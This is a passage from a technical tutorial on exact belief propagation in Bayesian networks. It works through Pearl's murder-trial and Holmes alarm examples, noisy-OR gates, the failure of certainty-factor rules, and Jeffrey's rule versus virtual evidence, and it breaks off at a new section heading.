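Division fails, though, if B's evidence rules out a suspect. A's belief in him and B's message about him are then both zero, and 0 / 0 is undefined. The product formula still works in this case.

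Timing can also cause errors. The child has to divide the parent's belief by the last message the parent has used, which may not be the latest one the child sent. Suppose the fingerprint report has just reached B, while A still shows its old belief of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). If B divides this belief by its new message of (0.75, 0.61, 0.54), it gets (0.753, 0.116, 0.131) after rescaling. B has removed evidence that A had not yet included, which wrongly lowers the first suspect's probability from 0.8 to 0.753. The 1982 scheme avoided this error by having the parent acknowledge each message, so that the child divided by the last one acknowledged.

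It is tempting to skip the subtraction and compute B's probabilities from the full belief in A:

BEL(B = i) = Σⱼ P(B = i | A = j) × BEL(A = j)

Textbooks give this formula as Jeffrey's rule, but Pearl warned against using it here. After the fingerprint report, it puts the probability that the first suspect held the weapon last at 0.687, but the correct value is 0.738. The error arises because the report changed the probability of B given A, and the formula still uses the old table. Treating 0.687 as B's new π and multiplying in the report again gives 0.761, which is too high because it counts the fingerprints twice, once directly and once through A.

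### Why the answers are exact

Leaving out the child's contribution stops the loop, but we must still show that the processors settle on the right numbers. Pearl's 1982 proof uses induction, first up the tree and then down.

λ is set correctly at the leaves. An observed leaf has 1 for the value seen and 0 for the others. A leaf with no evidence has 1 for every entry, because the probability of no evidence is 1 whatever the leaf's value. Now suppose λ is correct at all the children of an unobserved node B. The evidence below each child depends on B only through that child, so the weighted average in the lambda message equals the probability of that evidence given B. The evidence below different children is independent given B, so the product of their messages is the probability of all the evidence below B, which is the definition of λ(B). Repeating the argument level by level shows that λ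 is correct up to the root.

The second half starts at the root, where π is the prior and so correct by definition. Suppose π is correct at some node A, and let B be one of its children. Multiplying π(A) by the messages from A's other children, and rescaling, gives the probabilities of A on all the evidence outside B's part of the tree. This is the pi message. Given A, the outside evidence has no further bearing on B, so the sum over A's values gives the probabilities of B on that same evidence, which is the definition of π(B). The argument then repeats downwards to the leaves. With both lists correct at every node, their product is the exact updated probability. (At an observed node, the settings give probability 1 to the value seen, and the node sends the correct messages in both directions.)

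The proof also shows why the messages stop changing. Each λ depends only on values further down, so the λ lists settle from the bottom up. No π affects a λ, so once the λ lists are fixed, the π lists settle from the top down.

The processors can work in any order and still finish with the same numbers, but a program on one machine can follow the order of the proof. *Towards characterizing the value of edge embeddings in Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes this order for Ising models, which are networks of two-valued variables from physics. One round of messages from the leaves to the root and another from the root to the leaves are enough to compute every marginal correctly. Any node can be the root, because the links in an Ising model have no direction.

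The bookkeeping does not depend on using probabilities. In *Propagation of Belief Functions* (2013), Shenoy, Shafer and Mellouli extend the scheme to belief functions, a way of weighing evidence that can leave some belief uncommitted between the answers. They credit the basic idea of local computation to Pearl and say they do not believe it appears in the earlier Bayesian literature.

### The alibi, and an error in the 1986 paper

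Now the first suspect produces his alibi. A's processor multiplies the two lambda messages it holds, (0.75, 0.61, 0.54) from the fingerprints and (0.1, 1, 1) from the alibi, to get λ(A) = (0.075, 0.61, 0.54). Multiplying by the prior of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) gives (0.060, 0.061, 0.054), which sums to 0.175. The new belief is

BEL(A) = (0.343, 0.349, 0.309)

A's message to B contains the prior and the alibi but not the fingerprints. Its entries are (0.08, 0.10, 0.10) before scaling. From these, B's processor computes π(B) = (0.30, 0.35, 0.35) and, with the fingerprint report,

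BEL(B) = (0.384, 0.336, 0.280)

The second suspect is now the most likely killer by a small margin, although the first is still the most likely to have held the weapon last.

There are only nine combinations of killer and last holder, so we can check these answers against the full table. Each entry below is the product of the prior, the alibi likelihood, the probability of the holder given the killer, and the fingerprint likelihood.

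| | 1 held it last | 2 held it last | 3 held it last | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 is the killer | 0.0512 | 0.0048 | 0.0040 | 0.0600 |
| 2 is the killer | 0.0080 | 0.0480 | 0.0050 | 0.0610 |
| 3 is the killer | 0.0080 | 0.0060 | 0.0400 | 0.0540 |
| Total | 0.0672 | 0.0588 | 0.0490 | 0.1750 |

Dividing the row totals by 0.175 gives the belief in A, and doing the same with the column totals gives the belief in B. Both match the results of message passing.

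The 1986 paper prints different answers, (0.404, 0.333, 0.263) for A and (0.423, 0.326, 0.251) for B. These figures still make the first suspect the most probable killer by a clear margin. The paper's formula is correct, but the arithmetic below it contains an error. It multiplies λ(A) by (0.84, 0.085, 0.076), the belief in A from before the alibi, instead of by the prior, (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). That belief already included the fingerprints, which λ(A) also includes, so the printed belief in A is the prior times the alibi times the square of the fingerprint message. Since the fingerprints favour the first suspect, counting them twice makes his probability too high. Two decimal points in the same line are also misplaced, but these errors cancel.

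The line for B seems to have inherited the error. The paper correctly gives π(B) as (0.30, 0.35, 0.35), but then multiplies the fingerprint report by (0.334, 0.343, 0.317), which can't be a probability distribution because it sums to 0.994. These numbers probably came from the mistaken belief in A. If we divide that belief by B's message once and apply the table, we get (0.340, 0.343, 0.317), which differs only in the first entry. The division removes one copy of the fingerprint evidence but leaves the other, which then returns to B as if it were new. The same evidence is therefore counted twice, which Pearl warns against a few lines later.

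*Bayesian Inference III*, a set of University of Arizona course slides, works through the same trial and reaches the right answers, apart from a rounding difference in the last digit of one figure. The slides enter the alibi as (1, 10, 10), which gives the same result as (0.1, 1, 1) because the ratios are the same.

A reader without a corrected version could still have caught the error by changing the order of the evidence. Under the correct rules, the first suspect's probability of being the killer ends at 0.343 whichever piece arrives first. The mistaken procedure multiplies the whole of λ(A) into the current belief at each step, so it counts the first piece of evidence twice. The probability then ends at 0.404 if the fingerprints come first and at 0.05 if the alibi does.

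The sums before scaling provide another check. If the processors send their π messages unscaled, then at every node the products of λ and π must sum to the probability of all the evidence. After the alibi, the correct sum is 0.175 at both A and B. Squaring the fingerprint message lowers the sum at A to 0.111, which reveals the mistake. This check takes little computation even in a tree far too large for a full table. However, it would not detect a duplicate that the modeller had entered as a separate child, because every node would then have the same wrong sum.

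Keeping the contributions separate also lets a processor withdraw evidence that turns out to be bad. Suppose the witness behind the alibi admits to lying. A's processor still has the prior, the fingerprint message and the alibi as three separate lists, so it can replace the alibi with (1, 1, 1), and its belief in the first suspect's guilt returns to 0.839. Pearl also thought that such a record would help people retrace and explain their reasoning. For example, a lawyer can read from B's message to A how strongly the fingerprints count against the first suspect. The fingerprints favour his guilt over the second suspect's by 0.75 to 0.61, with or without the alibi.

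## Updating when one effect has several possible causes

The tree rules allow each variable only one parent, but Holmes's alarm has two possible causes. To fit it into a tree, a modeller would have to merge burglary and earthquake into one variable with four values: neither, burglary only, earthquake only, and both. Kim and Pearl objected in 1983 that people weigh such causes against each other as separate variables, each belonging to its own area of knowledge. Their paper extended message passing to singly connected graphs, or polytrees. In these graphs a node may have several parents, but at most one path joins any two nodes when the direction of the arrows is ignored. Pearl credits Jin Kim with deriving the equations, which Kim used in CONVINCE, a decision support system.

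### The messages at a node with two parents

Let A now be the alarm, B the burglary and E the earthquake. The alarm's processor receives a pi message from each parent and a lambda message from each child. As before, λ(A) is the product of the lambda messages from the children. The list π(A) now needs a sum over both parents:

π(A = i) = Σⱼ Σₖ P(A = i | B = j, E = k) × π_A(B = j) × π_A(E = k)

The belief is still α × λ(A) × π(A), and the message to a child is still α × π(A) times the lambda messages from the other children.

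The message to a parent changes more, because the processor has to average over the other parent:

λ_A(B = j) = Σₖ π_A(E = k) × Σᵢ P(A = i | B = j, E = k) × λ(A = i)

The inner sum is the probability of the evidence below the alarm, given one combination of burglary and earthquake states. The outer sum weights these probabilities by how likely each earthquake state is, given the evidence from the earthquake's side. Swapping B and E gives the message to the earthquake.

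Two steps in the derivation need justification. The first is multiplying the two pi messages to get the probability of a combination of causes. We can multiply them because the evidence above the burglary and the evidence above the earthquake lie in separate parts of the graph, which meet only at the alarm.

The second is using π_A(E), a list of probabilities, inside a lambda message, which should contain likelihoods. The evidence on the alarm's side of the link to B includes the radio report as well as the call, so the likelihood should contain the prior probability of each state of the earthquake times the probability of the report in that state. By Bayes' rule, this product equals π_A(E) times the overall probability of the report. The overall probability of the report is the same whether or not there was a burglary, so α removes it.

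In a tree, the λ lists settle first because no π message affects them. Here the π message from the earthquake helps determine the λ message to the burglary, so the λ messages can't all settle first. The messages still settle, because each one depends only on messages that reach its sender over other links. Tracing these back takes us further from the receiver at every step, and because there is only one path between any two nodes, we must eventually reach a node with no other links. Kim and Pearl say the messages settle in at most as many rounds as the length of the longest path.

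### Why causes stay independent until there is evidence of their effect

Suppose Holmes hears the radio report before his neighbour phones. The earthquake's processor multiplies its prior of (0.001, 0.999) by the report's message of (0.9, 0.0001), which raises the probability of an earthquake to 0.900. The first number in each pair is for "yes". The earthquake's processor then sends (0.900, 0.100) to the alarm's processor, which raises the probability that the alarm is sounding from 0.011 to 0.812.

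The probability of a burglary should not change, because Holmes has no sign that the alarm has sounded. In the formula, λ(A) is still (1, 1), so for each combination of causes the inner sum is P(alarm sounds) + P(alarm silent) = 1. The outer sum averages these values, so the message to the burglary's processor is (1, 1) whatever the earthquake's processor has sent. The probability of a burglary stays at 0.01.

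This is the algebraic counterpart of the rule that a common effect blocks a path until it or one of its descendants is known. Kim and Pearl called it a pleasing characteristic, because without it a node could gain support from "purely mental constructs". It also holds for continuous variables, where integrals replace the sums. *Implementation of Continuous Bayesian Networks Using Sums of Weighted Gaussians* (2013) derives it for messages built from weighted bell curves.

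### The call and the radio report

Now take the story in its original order. The neighbour phones, and the call sends the alarm the message (0.9, 0.001). The alarm's processor computes the inner sum for each combination of causes:

- with both causes, 0.99 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.89101;
- with either cause alone, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.8101;
- with neither, 0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001899.

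There is no report yet, so the earthquake's pi message is its prior. The two entries of the message to the burglary are

0.001 × 0.89101 + 0.999 × 0.8101 = 0.8102 for a burglary

0.001 × 0.8101 + 0.999 × 0.001899 = 0.0027 for no burglary

Multiplying by the prior of (0.01, 0.99) gives (0.008102, 0.002680), and dividing by their sum, 0.010782, gives a probability of 0.751 for a burglary. The message to the earthquake is (0.8109, 0.0100), which raises its probability from 0.001 to 0.075. The call makes each cause about 75 times as probable as before, so a burglary is still ten times as probable as an earthquake.

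Then Holmes hears the report. The earthquake's processor again sends the alarm (0.900, 0.100). Its own belief in an earthquake is now 0.9986, because it has the call as well as the report to go on, but the message leaves out what came from the alarm. With these new weights, the alarm's message to the burglary becomes

0.900 × 0.89101 + 0.100 × 0.8101 = 0.883 for a burglary

0.900 × 0.8101 + 0.100 × 0.001899 = 0.729 for no burglary

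The message's likelihood ratio for a burglary was about 300 to 1 before the report and is only 1.2 to 1 after it, so the probability of a burglary falls to 0.0121. An earthquake would probably have set off the alarm anyway, so the call is almost as likely without a burglary as with one.

| Evidence | Burglary | Earthquake | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0010 | 0.0109 |
| Report only | 0.0100 | 0.9001 | 0.8119 |
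| Call only | 0.7514 | 0.0752 | 0.9083 |
| Call and report | 0.0121 | 0.9986 | 0.9997 |

The probability of a burglary falls but remains above its original 0.01, partly because the alarm is slightly more likely to sound with both causes than with an earthquake alone. If Holmes had felt the earthquake himself, the probability would be 0.0110. The rest of the difference comes from the chance that the earthquake report is false, which would leave the call unexplained.

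Direct summation gives the same figures. For each combination of burglary and earthquake, we multiply the two priors by the probability of the call and then by the probability of the report. The entries are in millionths.

| | Call | Call and report |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary and earthquake | 8.9 | 8.02 |
| Burglary only | 8,092.9 | 0.81 |
| Earthquake only | 802.0 | 721.80 |
| Neither | 1,878.1 | 0.19 |
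| Total | 10,781.9 | 730.82 |

After the call, the two burglary rows make up 8,101.8 of the 10,781.9 total, so the probability of a burglary is 0.751. After the report, they make up 8.83 of 730.82, and the probability falls to 0.0121. The probability of an earthquake, calculated the same way from the two earthquake rows, rises from 0.075 to 0.9986.

### When one cause makes another more likely

When an effect has several possible causes, evidence for one cause can make another less likely or more likely. Druzdzel notes both possibilities in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (2013) and gives an example of the first: after a good harvest, news that the weather was excellent makes it less likely that the farmer used an efficient fertiliser. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the condition that determines which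 happens.

For two yes-or-no causes that start out independent, we can get this condition from the likelihood ratio for a burglary. Once the alarm has sounded, the ratio is 0.99 / 0.9 = 1.1 if there was an earthquake and 0.9 / 0.001 = 900 if there wasn't. Because the first ratio is smaller than the second, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely. The first ratio is smaller exactly when the probability of the effect with both causes times its probability with neither is less than the product of its probabilities with each cause alone. For indirect evidence such as the call, we can make the same comparison using the probabilities of the call. Druzdzel found the existing condition inadequate when the effect has further causes whose state is unknown, and proposed a new one for such cases.

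Causes that work only together behave differently, because once the effect is seen, finding one cause can make the other more likely. The paper on qualitative propagation gives the example of a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition, and produces smoke. Suppose each is present independently with probability 0.1, and smoke appears with probability 0.9 if both are present and 0.01 otherwise. Seeing smoke raises the probability of flammable material to 0.52. Then finding a source of ignition raises it to 0.91, because the smoke is now much more likely to come from a fire.

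One cause can also explain away another completely. Pearl (1987), in *Distributed Revision of Composite Beliefs*, describes a circuit of three AND gates in a row, whose output is on only if all three inputs are on. A technician finds that the output is off but the second input is on, so the first input, the third or both must have failed. Suppose each input fails with probability 0.01. The last gate sends the message (1, 0.01) back along the wire from the previous gate. These are the probabilities of the output being off if that wire is off and if it is on, and the second is 0.01 because the third input must then have failed. Since the second input is on, the message passes unchanged through the other two gates to the first input. Multiplying it by the prior of (0.01, 0.99) gives (0.01, 0.0099), which normalizes to a probability of 0.503 that the first input has failed.

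The third input has the same probability of having failed. The two probabilities add up to slightly more than one because both inputs may have failed. If the technician tests the third input and finds it off, the message to the first input becomes flat, because the third input's failure accounts for the dead output whether or not the first has also failed. The first input's probability of failure then returns to exactly 0.01.

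### Effects with many causes

The formulas extend directly to a node X with k parents U₁ to Uₖ. In the form that Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (2013) give in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, the first is

π(x) = Σ P(x | u₁, …, uₖ) × π_X(u₁) × … × π_X(uₖ)

where the sum runs over every combination of the parents' values. The belief and the message to a child follow from π(x) as before. The message to the parent Uᵢ is

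λ_X(uᵢ) = α × Σₓ λ(x) × Σ P(x | u₁, …, uₖ) × the product of the pi messages from the other parents

where the second sum runs over every combination of the other parents' values.

With k yes-or-no parents, π(x) is a sum over 2ᵏ combinations. A node with 30 parents would need over a billion terms, even if the rest of the graph were sparse. Pearl's result that updating takes time proportional to the longest path therefore assumes that no node has too many parents. This matters in practice because diseases often have more than a dozen known causes, according to *Parameter adjustment in Bayes networks. The generalized noisy OR-gate* (Díez, 2013).

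Kim and Pearl already thought that experts would find even the two-parent table troublesome to fill in. They proposed building it from one table for each cause, treating "sounding" as dominant, so that the alarm is silent only if neither cause sets it off. This is the idea behind the noisy-OR gate, which also shortens the calculation. Let cᵢ be the probability that cause i sets off the effect if it is present, and let pᵢ be the probability that it is present, taken from its pi message. The probability that the effect is absent, given the evidence above it, is then

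(1 − leak) × (1 − c₁p₁) × (1 − c₂p₂) × … × (1 − cₖpₖ)

Each cause contributes one factor, so twelve causes need twelve factors and the leak instead of a table with 4,096 rows. Before any evidence, the probability of no alarm is 0.999 × 0.991 × 0.9991 = 0.9891, so the probability of an alarm is 0.0109, the same as in the full table.

The messages to the parents are just as cheap. Let Qᵢ be the same product without the factor for cause i. The effect is absent with probability Qᵢ if cause i is absent and (1 − cᵢ) × Qᵢ if it is present. The message to cause i therefore has these two entries:

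λ(yes) − [λ(yes) − λ(no)] × (1 − cᵢ) × Qᵢ if cause i is present

λ(yes) − [λ(yes) − λ(no)] × Qᵢ if cause i is absent

Here λ(yes) and λ(no) are the two entries of λ at the effect. If they are equal, the bracketed terms are zero and the message is flat. Díez and Mira, in *Distributed inference in Bayesian networks*, suggest moving part of this computation to the links. Each link can store its own cᵢ and convert the messages that pass along it. Díez also extends the gate to effects that come in degrees, such as a mild or severe disease. The effect then takes the highest degree that any of its causes produces by itself.

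If Holmes learns that the alarm is silent, λ(yes) is 0 and λ(no) is 1, so these entries give the message (1 − cᵢ) × Qᵢ against Qᵢ. The other causes affect only Qᵢ, which cancels, so silence divides the odds on a burglary by ten whether or not there was an earthquake, apart from the rounding in the alarm's table. *"Conditional Inter-Causally Independent" Node Distributions, a Property of "Noisy-Or" Models* (2013) is named after this property. Under a noisy-OR gate, the causes become dependent when the effect is present but stay independent when it is definitely absent.

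### Why rules of fixed strength fail

The expert systems of the 1970s gave each rule a fixed strength, regardless of other evidence. *The Certainty Factor Model* applies such a program to Holmes's case. A certainty factor is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how much a piece of evidence changes belief in a conclusion. The program multiplies positive factors along a chain of rules. When two positive factors x and y support the same conclusion, it combines them as x + y − xy.

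In the article's example, calls from two neighbours support the alarm with factors of 0.5 and 0.9, which combine to 0.95. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" has a factor of 0.99, so the calls give a burglary support of 0.94. This part works reasonably well, because both calls support the burglary through the alarm. But the radio report then supports an earthquake with 0.9998, and an earthquake supports an alarm with 0.95. If we carry the arithmetic through, the earthquake report raises support for the alarm to 0.997, and so raises support for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99.

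The rule uses only the strength of belief in the alarm, not its source. In Holmes's network, the report raises the probability of an alarm from 0.908 to 0.9997 but sharply lowers the probability of a burglary. A message-passing processor can handle this because it keeps evidence from causes (π) separate from evidence from effects (λ).

Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary, such as the one with a factor of −0.7 that the article considers, would not fix the program. The program would apply the rule even if nobody had phoned, when news of an earthquake should make no difference. With the probabilities used here, the news divides the odds on a burglary by about 247 if Holmes has received the call and leaves them unchanged if he hasn't, so no single strength fits both cases. The program would need a separate rule for every combination of observations, and the number of rules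 would grow exponentially.

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, trace the mistake to two meanings of "modular". A programmer can always add a rule without rewriting the others, but the others may no longer be correct.

Bayesian networks are modular in a weaker sense, which Heckerman and Horvitz think is the right one for uncertain reasoning. In their continuation of the story, Holmes realises that it is the first of April and remembers the trick he played on his neighbour a year ago. The modeller adds a node for April Fools' Day with an arrow to the call and revises only the call's table, leaving those for the burglary, the earthquake and the alarm unchanged. Suppose the neighbour phones with probability 0.1 on that date even if the alarm is silent. The message from the call to the alarm is then (0.9, 0.1) instead of (0.9, 0.001), and without the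 radio report the probability of a burglary would be 0.075 rather than 0.751.

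## Entering evidence that is itself uncertain

So far Holmes has been certain that the neighbour phoned and that the radio reported an earthquake. Suppose instead that his only evidence is a text from the neighbour, "80% sure that's your alarm". She may mean that the sound she hears is four times as likely if his alarm is ringing as if it isn't. In that case, his probability of an alarm rises from 0.011 to only 0.042, and that of a burglary from 0.010 to 0.036. Or she may be giving her conclusion, that the alarm is now ringing with probability 0.8. If he adopts that conclusion, the two probabilities rise to 0.8 and 0.66.

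*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) calls the description of the sound "evidence with uncertainty" and the conclusion "evidence of uncertainty". The description is virtual evidence, like the fingerprint report. The conclusion is usually called soft evidence and has its own updating rule.

### Two rules and a conversion

For virtual evidence about a variable Y, with relative likelihoods L(y), the new probabilities are the old ones times the likelihoods, rescaled:

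P′(x, y) = α × L(y) × P(x, y)

Soft evidence is a list R(y) of new probabilities for Y. Richard Jeffrey gave the rule for it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965):

P′(x) = Σ P(x | y) × R(y), summed over the values of Y

Jeffrey's example is a piece of cloth seen by candlelight. Before looking, a man gives green, blue and violet the probabilities 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40. Afterwards he gives them 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, but he can't state anything he learned for certain that would justify the change. If the probability that the cloth will sell tomorrow is 0.4 for green or blue and 0.8 for violet, Jeffrey's rule lowers his probability of a sale from 0.56 to 0.42.

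The rule changes the probabilities of the colours but keeps all probabilities conditional on colour fixed, including the probability of a sale given each colour. Bradley (2012) and his co-authors derive it from two principles: the new beliefs must fit what the person has learned, and beliefs about which the person has learned nothing must not change.

To turn soft evidence into virtual evidence, we divide the new probabilities by the old:

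L(y) = R(y) / P(y)

This works because P(x | y) × R(y) equals P(x, y) × R(y) / P(y). For the cloth, the likelihoods are in the ratio 56 : 20 : 3. For Holmes, raising the probability of an alarm from 0.011 to 0.8 takes a likelihood ratio of about 364 to 1, far more than the 4 to 1 for a neighbour who only describes the sound. A value with probability zero stays at zero under either rule, because no likelihood can raise it. Chan and Darwiche (2003) analyse the two methods together in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, and Peng and colleagues credit them with this conversion. *A Belief Revision Framework for Revising Epistemic States with Partial Epistemic States* extends Jeffrey's rule to ranking functions, where evidence can also be uncertain.

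### The dummy child

Virtual evidence needs no new propagation rules because it enters the network as an extra child, as the fingerprint report did. The modeller adds a yes-or-no node U, whose only parent is the variable the evidence concerns, and fills in U's table so that the probability of "yes" given each value y of that variable is proportional to L(y). For the text message, these probabilities could be 0.8 with an alarm and 0.2 without. Holmes then treats U as observed to be "yes", and U sends the alarm node the message (0.8, 0.2).

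The neighbour's phone call is evidence of this kind, so Holmes could have left it out of the graph and entered virtual evidence of 900 to 1 on the alarm instead.

Giving U only one parent assumes that someone who knows whether the alarm is ringing would learn nothing from the text about burglaries, earthquakes or the other reports. When this assumption holds, each report gets its own child node, and the reports can arrive in any order.

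Soft evidence can enter the network the same way after conversion, but the conversion must divide by the current belief, which may differ from the original prior. If Holmes has already heard about the earthquake, his probability of an alarm is 0.812. Lowering it to 0.8 requires a likelihood ratio of 0.93 to 1, so the neighbour's "80%", read as a conclusion, is now slight evidence against an alarm.

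### A case where order matters

Two friends, X and Y, each vote yes with probability 0.5, and they vote the same way with probability 0.8. Let x mean that X votes yes, and y that Y does. Then P(x, y) is 0.4, the probability that both vote no is also 0.4, and the two ways of disagreeing have probability 0.1 each. We then receive two pieces of soft evidence, P(x) = 0.8 and P(y) = 0.3.

If we apply Jeffrey's rule to the two inputs in turn, only the second is still satisfied at the end. Setting P(x) to 0.8 first raises P(y) to 0.68, and then setting P(y) to 0.3 lowers P(x) to 0.632. If we start with y instead, setting P(y) to 0.3 lowers P(x) to 0.38, and then setting P(x) to 0.8 raises P(y) from 0.3 to 0.525.

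| Procedure | Final P(x) | Final P(y) |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey's rule, x then y | 0.632 | 0.300 |
| Jeffrey's rule, y then x | 0.800 | 0.525 |
| Virtual evidence, 4:1 for x and 3:7 for y, either order | 0.710 | 0.477 |

The virtual evidence in the last row has the ratios that would produce 0.8 and 0.3 if each report were entered alone. Entered together, the reports produce neither number, because each one also changes the probability of the other friend's vote.

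Converting the steps of Jeffrey's rule into ratios shows why the order matters. Lowering P(y) from 0.5 to 0.3 takes evidence of 7 to 3 against y. Lowering it from 0.68, its value after the input about x, takes almost 5 to 1. Raising P(x) to 0.8 takes 4 to 1 from 0.5 but 6.5 to 1 from 0.38. So the two sequences contain different evidence, even though their target probabilities are the same.

### Is the order-dependence a fault?

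In *A Note on Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1978), Hartry Field proposed that an experience should supply a strength that multiplies the old probabilities, instead of the new probability that Jeffrey's rule takes as input. In the version given in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026), Field's rule is the same as the rule for virtual evidence, so the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result.

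Field held that the strength of the evidence depends on the stimulation of the senses. Daniel Garber objected in *Field and Jeffrey Conditionalization* (1980) that a person could then become nearly certain by looking at the same thing repeatedly. If one glance by candlelight favours green by 4 to 1, five identical glances would favour it by 1,024 to 1, though the person learns almost nothing from the later ones. In a network, this is the mistake of treating five reports as independent given the colour when they all depend on the same bad light.

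Wagner (2002), in *Probability Kinematics and Commutativity*, keeps Field's mathematics but drops the physiology. He argues that the worry about order is unjustified, because two people have learned the same thing when their odds change by the same factor, called a Bayes factor, not when they end with the same probabilities. In the example, the sequence "x, then y" has Bayes factors of 4 to 1 for x and about 5 to 1 against y. Applying the same factors in reverse order first lowers P(y) to 0.168, not 0.3. The second step then brings P(x) to 0.632 and P(y) to 0.3, the same values as before.

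The factor has to apply to the odds. Wagner later pointed out a subtle error by Jeffrey, who had tried to secure order-independence with the quotients of new to old probabilities. One difficulty with quotients is that they can give probabilities that don't sum to one. Moving P(x) from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the probability of x by 1.6 and that of its opposite by 0.4. If P(x) starts at 0.38 instead, the same quotients give 0.608 and 0.248, which sum to 0.856.

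On the other side, Chan and Darwiche consider reports meant "all things considered". Such a report already takes earlier evidence into account, so it should override earlier reports. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.8 at breakfast and 0.3 at lunch, a listener who trusts her should end the day at 0.3. If the forecasts had come in the reverse order, he should end it at 0.8. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* links order-dependence to an attraction of Jeffrey's approach, which is that whatever a person learns can remain open to revision. Someone who thinks he has seen a friend across the street can change his mind on hearing that the friend is abroad. But virtual evidence also allows such revision, since later evidence can outweigh any finite ratio. Revisability alone is therefore no reason to accept order-dependence.

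*Quantum Belief Characterization* (2026) traces the order-dependence to the fact that soft evidence has meaning only relative to what the person currently believes. On this view, Field and Wagner are right about reports of what someone observed, and Chan and Darwiche about reports of what someone concluded. Jeffrey's rule goes wrong when a person applies it to a number from an earlier state of belief as though that number were a new conclusion.

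### Pearl's objection to Jeffrey's rule

In *Jeffrey's Rule, Passage of Experience, and Neo-Bayesianism* (1990), Pearl made a different complaint, that the rule often leads to paradoxical conclusions when people apply it without checking that it fits the case. The rule is valid only if the new evidence bears on X solely through Y. It failed in the murder trial because the fingerprint report broke this condition. Checking the condition requires knowing where the evidence attaches to the graph, and anyone who knows that can add the evidence as a node and condition on it in the ordinary way. Pearl therefore doubted that Jeffrey's rule was ever needed.

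Jeffrey's defenders can reply that the man with the candle has no statement to condition on. The dummy child supplies one in name only, since it stands for "whatever I just saw". *Superconditioning* (2024) generalises this move by representing shifts in belief as conditioning on propositions in a finer space, and calls these propositions formal idealisations. Gyenis's *Bayes rules all* (2014) likewise treats Jeffrey's rule as a special case of Bayesian learning, provided that the propositions a person can learn from may outnumber those whose probabilities are updated. These results show that Pearl is right about the mathematics, but they don't determine which numbers the man should use.

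*The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* takes up that question and argues that the man can't update on colour alone, but has to consider finer possibilities that include the lighting and the state of his eyes. Suppose he thinks the candle may have a green tint, independently of the colour of the cloth. Jeffrey's rule applied to colour keeps the two independent, so if he later learns that the light was green, his belief that the cloth is green won't change, even though the tint explains away what he saw. A dummy child of colour alone has the same defect. The remedy is to make colour and lighting both parents of the glance, just as burglary and earthquake are both parents of the alarm. Pearl's demand for a graph seems hard to avoid here.

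### Satisfying several fixed probabilities at once

Peng and colleagues reject both the order-dependent answer and the compromise of 0.710 and 0.477. They treat soft evidence as a true observation of a distribution, as when a survey establishes how often something happens, and want the final beliefs to match every such input. Iterated proportional fitting achieves this by applying Jeffrey's rule to each input in turn and repeating the cycle until the beliefs stop changing. For the two friends, P(x) is 0.632, 0.782, 0.798 and 0.800 after successive rounds, and P(y) returns to 0.3 at the end of each round.

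Of all the distributions that meet the inputs, the result has the smallest relative entropy to the original. Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Starting with y gives the same result. The friends now agree with probability 0.49, down from 0.8. Most of this drop is unavoidable, because no distribution with P(x) = 0.8 and P(y) = 0.3 lets them agree more than half the time.

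Peng and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the fitted distribution has the smallest total variation, the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. In this example, the fitted probabilities are 0.293 for two yes votes, 0.507 for x alone, 0.007 for y alone and 0.193 for neither, a total change of 0.814. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.5, 0 and 0.2 meet both inputs with a total change of only 0.8. Peng and colleagues compare the fitted distribution only with others that give X and Y the same joint probabilities, which is too narrow a comparison. Their result about relative entropy is unaffected.

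In a network, ordinary message passing can do the fitting. At each step, the program divides the target by the current belief, enters the quotient as virtual evidence and propagates. The accumulated ratios for the two friends come to 10.5 to 1 for x and 6.9 to 1 against y, much stronger than the original 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, because each has to offset the effect of the other. Peng and colleagues also tried fitting a joint table of just the variables with soft evidence, then propagating once. With four inputs in an artificial network of 240 variables, this took 3 seconds, while repeated propagation took 103. With eight inputs in a network of 15 variables, it took 15 seconds, while repeated propagation took 0.7, because the joint table grows exponentially with the number of variables in it.

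Some sets of inputs can't all be satisfied at once. The expert who thought that each pair among three voters would disagree with probability 0.8 gave three such inputs, and trying to fit them would cycle for ever. Peng and colleagues gradually move the targets towards the current beliefs until the cycling stops. They proved that this converges for two inputs, and in their experiments it also converged for more. It may be wiser to go back to the expert, since a contradiction usually means that at least one number is wrong.

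### Telling which kind of report one has

Specialists disagree about these rules in practice. For *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024), a small group of them gave considerably different answers to an elementary question about updating on several pieces of evidence. *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators* (2022) criticizes most earlier comparisons for not specifying when each rule is appropriate. It argues that Jeffrey's rule concerns how uncertain the variable is given the evidence, while virtual evidence concerns how likely the evidence is given the variable.

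To tell whether a number is a likelihood ratio or a probability, we can ask the person who supplied it whether they would have given a different one if the event had been much rarer to begin with. A neighbour who is only comparing the noise with other noises would say no, and Holmes should enter her number as a likelihood ratio. If she would say yes, her number is a probability that already contains a prior, and Holmes has to find out whose prior it is and what other evidence went into it.

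Suppose the "80%" comes from a sound-recognition app tuned on recordings, half of them of burglar alarms. The app's prior was 0.5, so dividing that out leaves a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1, and Holmes's probability of a burglary should be 0.036. If a security firm gives the same figure using the local rate of alarms, which matches his own prior of 0.011, but hasn't heard about the earthquake, he should convert the figure to a ratio of 364 to 1 and enter the radio report separately. He should set the probability of an alarm to 0.8, without adjusting it for his other evidence, only if the firm has already taken account of everything he knows.

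## Updating undirected graphs and graphs with loops exactly

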